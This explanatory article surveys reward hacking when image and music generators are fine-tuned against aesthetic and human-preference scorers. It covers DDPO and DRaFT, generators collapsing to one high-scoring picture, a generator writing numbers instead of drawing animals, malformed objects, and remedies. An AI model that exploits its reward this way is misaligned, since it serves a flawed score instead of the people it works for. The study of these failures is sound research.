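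## Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on the aesthetic predictor

Since 2023, researchers have used the LAION predictor as a reward for image generators, and many have repeated the same small experiment. They fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that each name one of 45 common animals, with the predictor's score as the only reward. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced the experiment along with an algorithm called denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO).

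### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

To make high-scoring pictures more likely, a reinforcement-learning algorithm needs their current probability. This is impractical to calculate for a diffusion model, because many different paths through the noise can lead to the same picture. DDPO avoids the problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. At step t, the decision is which slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁ to produce from a noisy image xₜ and a prompt c. The usual samplers draw xₜ₋₁ from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction, so the probability of each decision is easy to compute.

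The scorer rates only the finished picture x₀, and every decision on the way to it receives the same credit. In its simplest form, DDPO changes the generator's weights in the direction

mean of Σ s(x₀) · ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c),

where the sum runs over the 50 denoising steps and the mean over the pictures in a batch. The gradient ∇ log p is the change in weights that would make a step more likely, and the score sets how far to move in that direction.

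DDPO compares each picture's score with the average for recent pictures from the same prompt, so a picture of a wolf is judged only against other wolf pictures and becomes less likely if it scores below their average. Each round generates 256 pictures and makes four small updates, with no KL penalty.

For the prompt "wolf", fine-tuning raised the mean score from 5.95 to 6.63 after the predictor had scored 20,000 pictures. Steering an unchanged generator with the same predictor reached only 6.14, and each picture took almost two minutes instead of four seconds.

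### Line drawings from a faulty scorer

The best-known result in Black and colleagues' paper, that DDPO turned naturalistic animals into stylised line drawings, was an accident. In a blog post about the work, *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2023), Black took the drawings as a sign of what the LAION predictor rates as beautiful, but admitted in a footnote that the scoring model had been "not exactly… correct".

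The explanation is in a GitHub thread, *reproducing the aesthetic experiment* (seashell123, 2023). A user had run a later version of the code and got no line drawings. The user's scores also started at 5.5, above the 5.1 where the paper's curve ended. Black replied that he had traced the difference to Google's TPU chips, which by default multiply numbers in a format with only two or three significant digits. For one test image, the rounding turned the CLIP embedding by about 37 degrees. The predictor's score depends only on the direction of that embedding, so the generator in effect trained against a different scorer. When Black tried the faulty version on LAION's own images, it gave the ugliest meme about the same score as the most beautiful painting.

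The line drawings are therefore not evidence of what the LAION predictor scores highly. They do show that a successful training run proves little about a scorer. The score rose as expected despite the fault, and Black still found the drawings more eye-catching than the correct results. Scoring a few memes and paintings beforehand would have exposed the fault. The "wolf" figures above start well over 5.1, so they presumably come from the repaired scorer.

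### Following the gradient

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) ran the same experiment with DRaFT, a gradient method. For comparison, they obtained new DDPO results from Black, because the published ones came from a buggy implementation. The corrected DDPO reached a mean score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries.

In its full form, DRaFT passes the scorer's gradient back from the finished picture through every denoising step. Each step uses the generator's weights, so DRaFT can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the score. For a 512 by 512 pixel picture, the scorer's gradient has 786,432 values, one for each of the three colours in each pixel, whereas DDPO uses only a single number per picture, the score itself.

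Following the chain through all 50 steps takes a lot of memory. Clark and colleagues reduce this by storing only the noisy image at each step and recomputing the rest when needed. They also keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones, a technique called LoRA. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the tuned layer multiplies it by W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W.

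Gradients became extremely large as they passed back through more steps, and training worked better when the program differentiated through only the last step instead of the full chain. The tuned weights still affect the whole picture, because the generator uses them at every step. A refinement called DRaFT-LV adds fresh noise to the finished picture, removes it, and includes the gradient from this repeated last step. With two repeats, training was about twice as efficient.

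Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximises the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. If this means that DRaFT needs that many times fewer reward queries to reach the same score, it would need fewer than 250 images where DDPO needs 50,000. Their standard DRaFT run for small experiments generates 8,000 images, which leaves plenty of room for over-optimisation.

### From better pictures to one picture

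In these runs, the pictures improved at first, but then the generator began to produce very similar high-scoring pictures whatever the prompt. According to Black's blog post, DDPO eventually destroyed all meaningful image content in every task the researchers tried. The DDPO paper's samples for the aesthetic reward don't show this stage because the researchers hand-picked the last version of each generator before it began to deteriorate.

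The predictor's blindness to the prompt makes this collapse possible. Write p₀(x|c) for the probability that the base model draws picture x for prompt c. The ideal tilted generator is then

p(x|c) = p₀(x|c) · exp(λs(x)) / Z(c),

with a separate Z(c) for each prompt. The score s(x) doesn't depend on c. Any connection between prompt and picture therefore has to come from the base model, and as λ grows the exponential overwhelms it. If one picture scores higher than all others, and the base model gives it even a tiny probability under every prompt, all prompts end up with that picture.

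Suppose the base model draws the right animal 999 times in 1,000 and a glowing landscape the other time. The predictor gives bees 5, wolves 6 and the landscape 8. At λ = 2, the landscape appears in 29% of the pictures for "bee" and 5% of those for "wolf". At λ = 4, the figures are 99% and 75%, so the lowest-scoring animals disappear first as λ rises. DDPO compares pictures for "wolf" only with each other, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because the landscape still scores higher than the average wolf.

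Any mean score is highest when the generator produces its best-scoring picture every time, so optimising it doesn't reward variety among the pictures for a single prompt. This is true even if the score depends on the prompt, so the aesthetic predictor's lack of access to the prompt doesn't explain why those pictures become alike. With a scorer that uses the prompt, though, the best picture for "wolf" can differ from the best one for "bee".

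Scorers that take the prompt into account can be exploited too. In another experiment, Black and colleagues used prompts that asked for a given number of animals. A vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The generator trained with DDPO learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One result had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

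The effects of training also spread beyond the training prompts. After DDPO training on the 45 animals, scores rose for 38 other animals and, to a lesser degree, for 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. This is useful while the pictures are improving, but it suggests that if training on a narrow set of prompts makes the pictures worse, it may make them worse for other prompts too.

### Three scorers and some failed remedies

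Clark and colleagues also trained generators on the 45 animals with two preference scorers, HPSv2 and PickScore, and compared the pictures with those from the aesthetic predictor, using the same starting noise. They did this once for photographs and once for paintings, because the scorers behave differently on the two. The pictures differed considerably between scorers, and training with HPSv2 generally made them more colourful and less photorealistic. All three scorers are supposed to reflect what people like, so differences this large suggest that much of the final style comes from the particular scorer.

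A separate test with more prompts roughly shows how much of the gain is specific to one scorer. On HPSv2, the base model averaged 0.270, a generator trained on HPSv2 averaged 0.354, and one trained on PickScore averaged 0.287. Training on PickScore therefore produced about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. That is still a real improvement by HPSv2's standard, since the best untuned generator in the comparison scored 0.279.

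The researchers then trained on a weighted sum of all three scores, with the same weights that *PRDP* (2024) later used to test a more stable form of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model followed some prompts better than the base model. It almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time. But it also added detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

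Clark and colleagues compared three ways of limiting the damage, training on HPSv2 and using PickScore as an independent check. They tried stopping early, adding a KL penalty, and multiplying the LoRA weights by a number below one after training, which moves the generator part of the way back to the base model. Scaling the weights worked best. It also takes less compute, because one training run is enough to try every setting, whereas each strength of KL penalty needs its own run. However, they applied the penalty only at the last denoising step, and a penalty on every step might have done better. PickScore is also an imperfect check on HPSv2, because both started from the same CLIP model and may share some errors.

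Two attempts to preserve variety under the aesthetic reward failed. One used dropout, which sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero, but the generator collapsed even with 95% of them at zero. This may be because the LAION network is linear. Dropout normally scales up the remaining values to compensate, so in a linear network the average score over all the random selections equals the ordinary score. Dropout makes the reward noisier, but the same picture still scores highest on average.

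The other attempt added a reward for differences between pictures in the same batch, measured either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. Neither measure gave satisfactory results. With a large weight on LPIPS, the pictures differed more, but their aesthetic scores fell and some became overly stylised. Varying colour and texture can increase this reward even if the pictures don't show the requested animals.

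### The predictor's favourite paintings

It would be useful to know whether the optimised pictures resemble the existing art that scored highly in the audit by Taylor and colleagues, such as Edouard Cortès's city views. Similar art scored highly when Clark and colleagues left the generator unchanged and searched for the prompt with the best aesthetic score. The best prompt was for a "stunning beautiful oil painting" of the animal in cinematic, golden-hour light. A search limited to pictures that the base model readily makes seems to lead to the same kind of art.

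DDPO's fine-tuned animal pictures scored 7.4 on average, while the median score was 7.09 for Cortès, one of the artists the predictor scores highest. If both groups used the same version of the predictor, the average animal outscored a typical Cortès painting. Few existing works score that high, so they offer little guidance to what a generator will produce at higher scores. The line drawings don't answer that question because they came from the faulty scorer, and no one seems to have compared the final pictures with the top-ranked paintings. Ranking a museum's collection always yields a variety of works, because each appears only once, while a generator can repeat its highest-scoring picture indefinitely.

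### Seven methods at the same score

Later papers have continued to use the aesthetic reward, often to show that a new method resists reward hacking. But a method can look resistant just because it hasn't raised the score much. In *Explore or Converge?* (August 2026), Yan, Peng and colleagues addressed this by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods until each reached an aesthetic score of about 6, then comparing them on other measures.

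| Method | Aesthetic score | FID | LPIPS variety | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.51 | – | 0.646 | 0.916 | 21.29 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 95.2 | 0.601 | 0.897 | 20.99 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 63.3 | 0.643 | 0.793 | 21.12 |
| D3PO | 5.97 | 72.4 | 0.640 | 0.829 | 21.10 |
| B2Diff | 6.03 | 53.3 | 0.647 | 0.965 | 21.09 |
| DenseReward | 6.01 | 74.3 | 0.548 | 0.723 | 21.41 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 101.4 | 0.517 | 0.676 | 21.31 |
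| SGPO (Yan and colleagues) | 5.97 | 49.4 | 0.653 | 0.998 | 21.56 |

FID measures how far the statistics of one set of pictures are from those of another, so a lower FID means the two sets are closer. The base model has no FID value, presumably because its own pictures were the reference. LPIPS variety is higher when the pictures differ more from one another.

Generators with nearly the same aesthetic score can differ widely in how much fine-tuning has changed them. Their FID ranges from 49 to 101, and some methods lose a fifth of the base model's variety while others lose none. ImageReward fell for five of the seven methods. These problems appeared after the aesthetic score had risen by only half a point, which left it far below DDPO's 7.4. TDPO had the worst FID, variety and ImageReward, although it was designed to counter over-optimisation.

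Yan and colleagues' own method, SGPO, came first on all of these measures. It divides the denoising steps into three stages and rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise, middle steps for the aesthetic score and for exploration, and late steps for staying close to the picture that the base model would have produced. The comparison slightly favours SGPO. TDPO had gained about a quarter more than SGPO when its training stopped (0.56 points against 0.45), and SGPO's training directly rewards closeness to the base model, which FID appears to measure. However, B2Diff gained more than SGPO and came close to it on FID and variety, so the size of the gain doesn't fully explain the differences between methods.

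Yan and colleagues blame reward hacking mainly on giving every denoising step the same final reward. That can hardly be the whole cause, because DRaFT collapses even though it differentiates through only the last step or last few steps. The way a method divides credit among the steps also doesn't change which picture scores highest. SGPO's advantage may come more from the other goals it adds to the reward. Yan and colleagues describe SGPO as largely robust at scores below 7, with a minor decline late in optimisation that they consider inevitable.

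### Listeners and a tuned piano generator

In these image experiments, the researchers judged the results of the aesthetic reward mostly by other scorers and their own impressions. In a similar experiment with music, listeners judged the results. For *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a small language model to write piano music as a sequence of notes, then used GRPO to optimise it against Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, a scorer trained on people's ratings of ten-second recordings. A program played the notes on a sampled piano, and the reward was the scorer's prediction of how much people would enjoy the result. Training lasted 200 rounds of 64 excerpts, with a KL penalty.

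Fourteen people from a university computer science department then rated excerpts from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Ratings rose by about 1.22 points on a ten-point scale. The tuned generator played more notes, left fewer pauses and varied the loudness more. The sample is small and not very representative, but the result is direct evidence that moderate optimisation against an aesthetic scorer can give people more of what they enjoy. The comparison slightly favoured the base model, because the researchers left out four prompts for which it had produced silence.

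Training for 1,000 rounds, and then for 1,000 rounds without the KL penalty, raised the predicted enjoyment further, but variety collapsed. The average of 1,000 outputs showed distinct patterns of notes, which means many pieces had the same notes at the same moments. Listeners didn't rate these versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether enjoyment fell, or by how much. Someone who heard a single excerpt might still have liked it, since the lack of variety only becomes apparent over several.

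Even after the moderate training, the generator's excerpts often scored higher than recordings by professional pianists. The scorer gave 7.60 for enjoyment to Vladimir Ashkenazy playing a Chopin waltz and 7.48 to a live Oscar Peterson performance. Jonason and colleagues attribute this to the scorer's limits rather than the generator's superiority. The score depends partly on the sound of the instrument. Average predicted enjoyment of the same ten pieces ranged from 5.35 to 6.60 across different sampled pianos. The generator couldn't exploit this, because it chose only the notes and the researchers kept the piano sound constant.

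## Human-preference scorers as rewards for image models

Because preference scorers receive the prompt, a generator trained against them should be less likely to produce the same picture for every prompt. Its images usually still roughly match the prompt, but they often have garish colours, stray decorations or malformed objects.

### From choices to scores

To train a preference scorer, developers show people two pictures made for the same prompt and record which one they choose. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that the probability of choosing picture x₁ over picture x₂ for prompt c depends only on the difference between their scores:

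P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(x₂, c) − s(x₁, c))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scorer to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, this means minimising

log(1 + exp(score of the rejected picture − score of the chosen picture)).

The ImageReward paper calls this the Bradley–Terry loss, while the PickScore and HPSv2 papers describe theirs as a KL divergence between predicted and recorded choices. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two losses are the same.

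The training loss depends only on differences between the scores of pictures for the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every wolf picture would leave the loss unchanged, so a wolf picture that scores higher than a bee picture isn't necessarily better. Training also doesn't directly constrain the scores of pictures unlike any that people compared.

HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and ImageReward is built on BLIP. HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL, a much larger model that takes both images and text. HPSv3 also predicts a bell curve for each picture's score instead of a single number, so that training can account for doubtful choices. The larger model improved accuracy far more than the bell curve did. On HPSv3's own test pairs, Ma and colleagues measured 63.5% accuracy with CLIP, 76.3% with Qwen2-VL, and 76.9% with Qwen2-VL and the bell curves.

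They had 9 to 19 people judge each newly annotated pair and trained only on pairs with a confidence of at least 95%. This filter removes careless choices, but also pairs on which people's tastes differ. To select good photographs for the comparisons, they retrained an aesthetic predictor, because the LAION version strongly favoured oil paintings.

### What the prompt adds

Ma and colleagues compared the scorers on held-out pairs from four datasets. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the scorer gave the higher score to the picture people had chosen.

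| Scorer | Comparisons in its training dataset | ImageReward pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs | HPSv2 pairs | HPSv3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| LAION predictor | none (ratings) | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 137,000 | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 584,000 | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
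| HPSv3 | 1.5 million | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

The LAION predictor beat ImageReward on two of the four datasets without using the prompt. Both pictures in a pair come from the same prompt, so they often match it about equally well and people choose by appearance. HPSv3's instructions to annotators include the warning "do not only consider the text and image correlation".

Scorers that see the prompt do much better on some pairs than scorers that don't. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues found that the LAION predictor was right on 51% of ordinary pairs from Pick-a-Pic, no better than guessing, while PickScore was right on 75%. PickScore was trained on that dataset, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

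Using the prompt can also make a scorer less reliable. Ba and colleagues had a language model expand short prompts, generated detailed pictures from the expanded versions, and scored the pictures against the short prompts. The LAION predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, ranked the detailed picture above an ordinary one in 78% of cases, compared with 75% for PickScore, 72% for HPSv2 and 58% for ImageReward. Ba and colleagues argue that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP treat any detail missing from the prompt as a mismatch. However, the researchers ranked the detailed pictures first because of how they had produced them, and someone who typed a short prompt might not want the extra detail.

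Suppose a preference score is the sum of a(x), for how good picture x looks, and m(x, c), for how well it matches prompt c. A picture that doesn't match the prompt can still outscore one that does if its lead in a is larger than its deficit in m. Giving the scorer the prompt therefore prevents collapse only if the score gives enough weight to the match and measures it accurately. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* found that several scorers' ratings of the match often differed from people's, and that over-optimisation was pronounced with a scorer that measured it poorly. The paper proposes TextNorm, which also scores the picture against prompts with contrasting meanings. Comparing these scores should largely cancel a(x), which is the same for every prompt. Fine-tuning with TextNorm won twice as many human comparisons for prompt match as fine-tuning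 with the original scorers.

### Four rewards for Janus-Pro

To compare the effects of different rewards, Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, which generates a picture as a sequence of tokens. They trained versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on each of four rewards: HPSv2, Grounding DINO (an object detector), a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, and HPSv2 combined with Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps.

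Training on a reward usually raised its own score and those of similar measures, while others fell. With HPSv2 as the reward, the HPSv2 and LAION aesthetic scores rose, but the detector and prompt-match scores fell. Training on the detector or the prompt-match scorer had the opposite effect and also lowered DeQA, a measure of image quality. PickScore and two other general measures did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains. With HPSv2 alone, the measurements began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

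Optimising for HPSv2 produced images with vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, and adding the detector didn't fix this. The detector and the prompt-match scorer led to simpler scenes with the requested objects in the middle, since a detector doesn't need an interesting background to recognise an object.

Under every reward, Hong and colleagues also found distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged objects, including a human body with a bear's head. They describe these artifacts as a universal form of reward hacking. But their other results suggest that Janus-Pro already had this fault and that the rewards mostly failed to remove it. On EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a multimodal model judges how faithful pictures are to reality, the 1B model scored 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after training on the four rewards. The 7B model scored 0.869 before training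 and between 0.854 and 0.896 afterwards. If training had made malformed objects much more common, these scores should have fallen further.

### The artifact test

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures to test whether the scorers can recognise such faults. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had identified artifacts in only one. The final column gives the share of pairs in which the artifact-free picture scored higher, counting a tie as half.

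| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Prompt-match scorer | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would give a share between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. HPSv2's share is within that range, and the LAION predictor's is slightly below it. In one pair, where both pictures show shoes and a chair, HPSv2 gave 0.329 to the clean picture and 0.336 to the one with artifacts.

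The low shares for the detector and the prompt-match scorer instead come from ties, as they gave both pictures the same score in about 70% of pairs. When the detector's scores differed, the clean picture scored higher in 46 of 59 pairs (78%), close to ArtifactReward's 81%. The detector seldom rewards an artifact, but it usually doesn't penalise one either, which fits the small changes on EvalAlign.

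### Better for the small model, worse for the large one

Hong and colleagues also tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. For example, a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce a picture of mooncakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each picture on consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

Hong and colleagues found that training the 1B model with HPSv2 as the reward raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452 and consistency from 0.242 to 0.296. The same reward lowered the 7B model's realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and its consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. Aesthetic quality rose in both. If realism is taken as the true quality, only the 7B run is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. On a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned models as judges, the total score also rose for the 1B model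 and fell for the 7B model.

HPSv2 training left the two models with similar realism, 0.452 and 0.475, although they had started far apart. Perhaps training pulls any generator towards the style the scorer rates highest, which improves a poor generator and makes a good one worse. Two model sizes aren't enough to establish this, but Ba and colleagues make a similar argument about Stable Diffusion. They expect existing preference scorers to improve older versions, which often get the prompt wrong, and to make the stronger version 3.5 worse. If so, a reward that worked on an older generator needs to be tested again before anyone uses it on a newer one.

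### A reward for avoiding artifacts

Since none of the existing scorers reliably penalised artifacts, Hong and colleagues built one that does. ArtifactReward shows the picture to Qwen2.5-VL, an existing model with 7 billion parameters, and asks whether it contains artifacts. The score is the probability of the answer "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

score = p(no) / [p(no) + p(yes)].

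About 200 labelled pictures were enough to develop the scorer, because the model's weights stay fixed and only the wording of the question changes. The search starts with a simple question. In each round, a language model looks at pictures that the scorer misclassified with the current wording, suggests what went wrong and writes new versions. The program keeps the versions that best predict the labels. The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic or surreal effects.

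Hong and colleagues then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward as an additional reward. The table gives the WISE scores without and with it.

| Model and main reward | Realism without | Realism with | Aesthetics without | Aesthetics with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, no training | 0.355 | – | 0.379 | – |
| 1B, HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.547 |
| 1B, detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.507 |
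| 1B, prompt match | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.506 | 0.510 |
| 1B, HPSv2 + detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.521 |
| 7B, no training | 0.547 | – | 0.553 | – |
| 7B, HPSv2 | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| 7B, detector | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| 7B, prompt match | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| 7B, HPSv2 + detector | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |

Realism rose in every run, most of all for the 7B model trained on HPSv2, which went from well below the original model to well above it. The aesthetic score fell by 0.06 to 0.09 whenever the reward included HPSv2, probably because the pictures lost some of their intense colour. In the other runs it hardly fell, or even rose. WISE's overall score weights aesthetics at only 10%, so the overall improvement that Hong and colleagues report would look smaller to someone who chose HPSv2 mainly for its effect on appearance.

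ArtifactReward's share of 0.80 on the 202 pairs may be too high, because Hong and colleagues don't say whether they kept those pairs separate from the pictures they used to choose the wording. The WISE results are better evidence, because a different model judged new pictures.

It is less clear whether ArtifactReward would still work after much longer optimisation. It ranked 39 of the 202 pairs wrongly, and a generator can exploit even a few such errors. Its scores may also become less reliable as the pictures drift, a problem that *HPSv3++* (2026) identifies in reinforcement learning for image generators generally. ArtifactReward also doesn't use the picture's prompt, so optimising strongly for this reward alone would probably favour very simple pictures, such as a blank wall with no hands to malform.

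The small number of labels is less of a weakness than it seems. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons, but they were training the models' weights. Here, Qwen2.5-VL has already learned a great deal about what hands and tennis rackets look like, and the 200 pictures only help choose a question. Labelling another 200 from the newly trained generator and repeating the search would also take little work, though Hong and colleagues don't report trying this. Without such updates, a generator trained for long enough would probably produce pictures that ArtifactReward wrongly accepts.

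### Combining rewards

A weighted sum of several scores is still a score, so a generator can exploit it too. Combining scorers helps if their errors differ, because a picture that one overrates gets an ordinary score from the others. It doesn't help with a fault that none of them detects.

The Janus-Pro results show both effects. For the 7B model, HPSv2 and the detector each lowered realism when used alone, but together they raised it from 0.547 to 0.570. Using both also gave better prompt consistency than using either alone. Malformed objects remained, since neither scorer penalised them much. T2I-R1, an existing method that adds the prompt-match scorer and a visual question-answering model to this pair, scored practically the same overall on WISE at 7B as the pair alone.

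Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 2 on a combination of rewards from ImageReward, from an object detector and from a measure of how evenly skin tones were distributed among generated people. Training on ImageReward alone raised the measured skin-tone imbalance from 0.567 to 0.659, while training on all three rewards reduced it to 0.499. Compared with training on each reward separately, the combined run achieved about 84% of the gain in ImageReward, 66% of the gain in object detection and 77% of the gain in skin-tone balance. A developer who adds a reward to protect one quality should therefore expect smaller gains in the others.

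Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) point out in *ReDiF* that when an algorithm standardises the combined reward, each part's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies within a batch. A scorer with a narrow range can therefore have almost no effect even if its weight is large.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining rewards. Training only on GenEval, which checks for the requested objects, often produced simplified compositions without backgrounds. Rewards that can be checked automatically, such as GenEval, were especially prone to hacking, sometimes very early in training. The paper's method trains on several rewards together but predicts each one separately, so that rewards with very different scales interfere less.

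### Gradient methods and reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues suspect that gradient methods are easier to hack than reinforcement learning. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward using 1.5 million prompts from real users, and compared their reinforcement-learning method with two gradient methods, ReFL and DRaFT. ReFL raised the mean ImageReward score from 0.17 to 1.29, while reinforcement learning reached 0.85 and DRaFT 0.82. But ReFL's pictures became overloaded with detail and high-frequency noise (rapid variation between neighbouring pixels). People preferred the pictures from reinforcement learning, then DRaFT's, then ReFL's.

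A plausible cause of the noise is that a scorer's gradient can point towards tiny pixel patterns that raise the score without improving the picture. Reinforcement learning only compares the scores of randomly sampled pictures, which blurs out such fine structure. Suppose the score has a ripple, sin(kx), along one direction, and sampling adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging over the sampling noise multiplies the ripple's height by exp(−k²σ²/2). When kσ is 3, about 1% of the ripple remains, while a steady slope in the score is unaffected.

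This protection comes from the random sampling. Tighkhorshid and colleagues note that both methods estimate the same gradient on average if they use the same random sampling process, though with different variance. But gradient methods often use a deterministic sampler, which removes the blurring.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that the gradient caused the worse pictures. ReFL had gained about 1.7 times as much ImageReward as reinforcement learning, so its pictures might have been worse because it had been optimised further. DRaFT is a fairer comparison, because its final score was close to that of reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement-learning run also kept training on ordinary images, which the LAION predictor had selected for their appearance, and the DRaFT run didn't. When Zhang and colleagues removed those images, reinforcement learning produced grainy artifacts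 and less realistic pictures too. The learning rates also differed between the methods.

Tighkhorshid and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with the gradient method under better-controlled conditions, using the same reward, starting point and training budget. They trained generators to produce in a few steps the pictures that the original generator produced in many. On small ImageNet pictures, reinforcement learning had an FID of 18.84 and the gradient method 21.72 (lower is better). With a reward based on four image models instead of one, the figures were 18.60 and 19.76, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated reinforcement-learning runs. Reinforcement learning also did better with Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, the reward measured similarity to the original generator's picture, so the result may not carry over to preference scorers. A worse FID also doesn't show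 whether the gradient method exploited the reward or just learned less. To save memory, the gradient method followed the reward through only part of the sampling process.

Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent hacking. Tighkhorshid and colleagues found that their own method also produced artifacts when trained too long, and Hong and colleagues' HPSv2 run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 rounds with each of ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 as the reward. All four made the pictures more attractive, but HPSv2 also led to meaningless accessories, unrequested objects and spots of light. HPSv3 produced far fewer of these. The algorithm was the same in every run, so the difference came from the scorer. However, Ma and colleagues judged these pictures by eye, and HPSv3 is their own scorer. HPSv3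 also marks down unattractive pictures even when the prompt asks for them, which is the weakness that Guo and colleagues found.

Gradient methods can also work well if training stops early enough. In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained an image generator on HPSv2 with a method similar to DRaFT. The scorer sometimes gave very high scores to poor pictures, so they stopped training early. Independent measures of prompt match still improved, with GenEval rising from 79.0 to 82.9 and T2I-CompBench from 55.3 to 59.5. They also saw fewer structural artifacts. FID worsened from 22.5 to 32.2, which they attribute to a shift in the kind of pictures the model produced. It had already worsened from 13.0 to 22.5 before the HPSv2 training, when they fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 carefully chosen images.

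Gradient methods may well over-optimise in fewer training steps, but these experiments don't show that they produce worse pictures at the same preference score. To test that, researchers would need to train the same generator on the same preference scorer once with each method, stop at equal scores and ask people to compare the pictures. The answer matters because researchers are still making gradient methods more practical. *VaRL* (2026), for example, trains a second network to predict the finished picture from a partly denoised one, so the gradient has to pass through only that network and one denoising step.

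## What a grammaticality classifier trained on CoLA measures

For text, the nearest equivalent of an aesthetic predictor is a classifier that estimates the probability that a sentence is acceptable English. Many such classifiers are trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, built to find out how much grammar neural networks learn. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, note that researchers often train classifiers on CoLA to assess the fluency of machine-written text. Similar scores also serve as rewards.

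### Sentences from linguistics publications

Linguists support claims about grammar with invented sentences, marking with an asterisk the ones that native speakers would reject. "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, but "Betsy buttered at the toast" isn't. For CoLA, Warstadt and colleagues collected 10,657 such sentences from 23 publications, mostly textbooks and research papers, and kept the original authors' verdicts as labels. About 70% of the sentences are acceptable. The unacceptable ones usually contain a single identifiable error, which may be in a word's form ("Maryann should leaving"), the sentence's structure ("What did Bill buy potatoes and?") or its meaning ("Kim persuaded it to rain").

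CoLA omits some unacceptable sentences by design. One is "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour", which is odd only if you know how long falls take. CoLA also excludes sentences that break only rules taught at school, such as the one against ending with a preposition, sentences that are wrong only under one reading, and sentences with invented words like "arrivable". Rare words were replaced with common ones, and fragments were expanded into full sentences, so "The Bill's book" became "The Bill's book has a red cover".

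The training set has 8,551 sentences from 17 of the publications. The validation and test sets have another 1,057 sentences from those same publications and 1,049 from the remaining six. Comparing a classifier's results on these two groups shows whether it has learned about English in general or about the examples that certain authors like to use.

### From language model to probability

Most recent CoLA classifiers start from a pretrained language model such as BERT, which has already learned a lot about English by predicting missing words in large amounts of text. Developers add a small output layer. The language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers h, and the new layer computes

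p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts these and usually all of the language model's own weights too. It minimises −log p for each acceptable sentence and −log(1 − p) for each unacceptable one, so confident mistakes cost the most.

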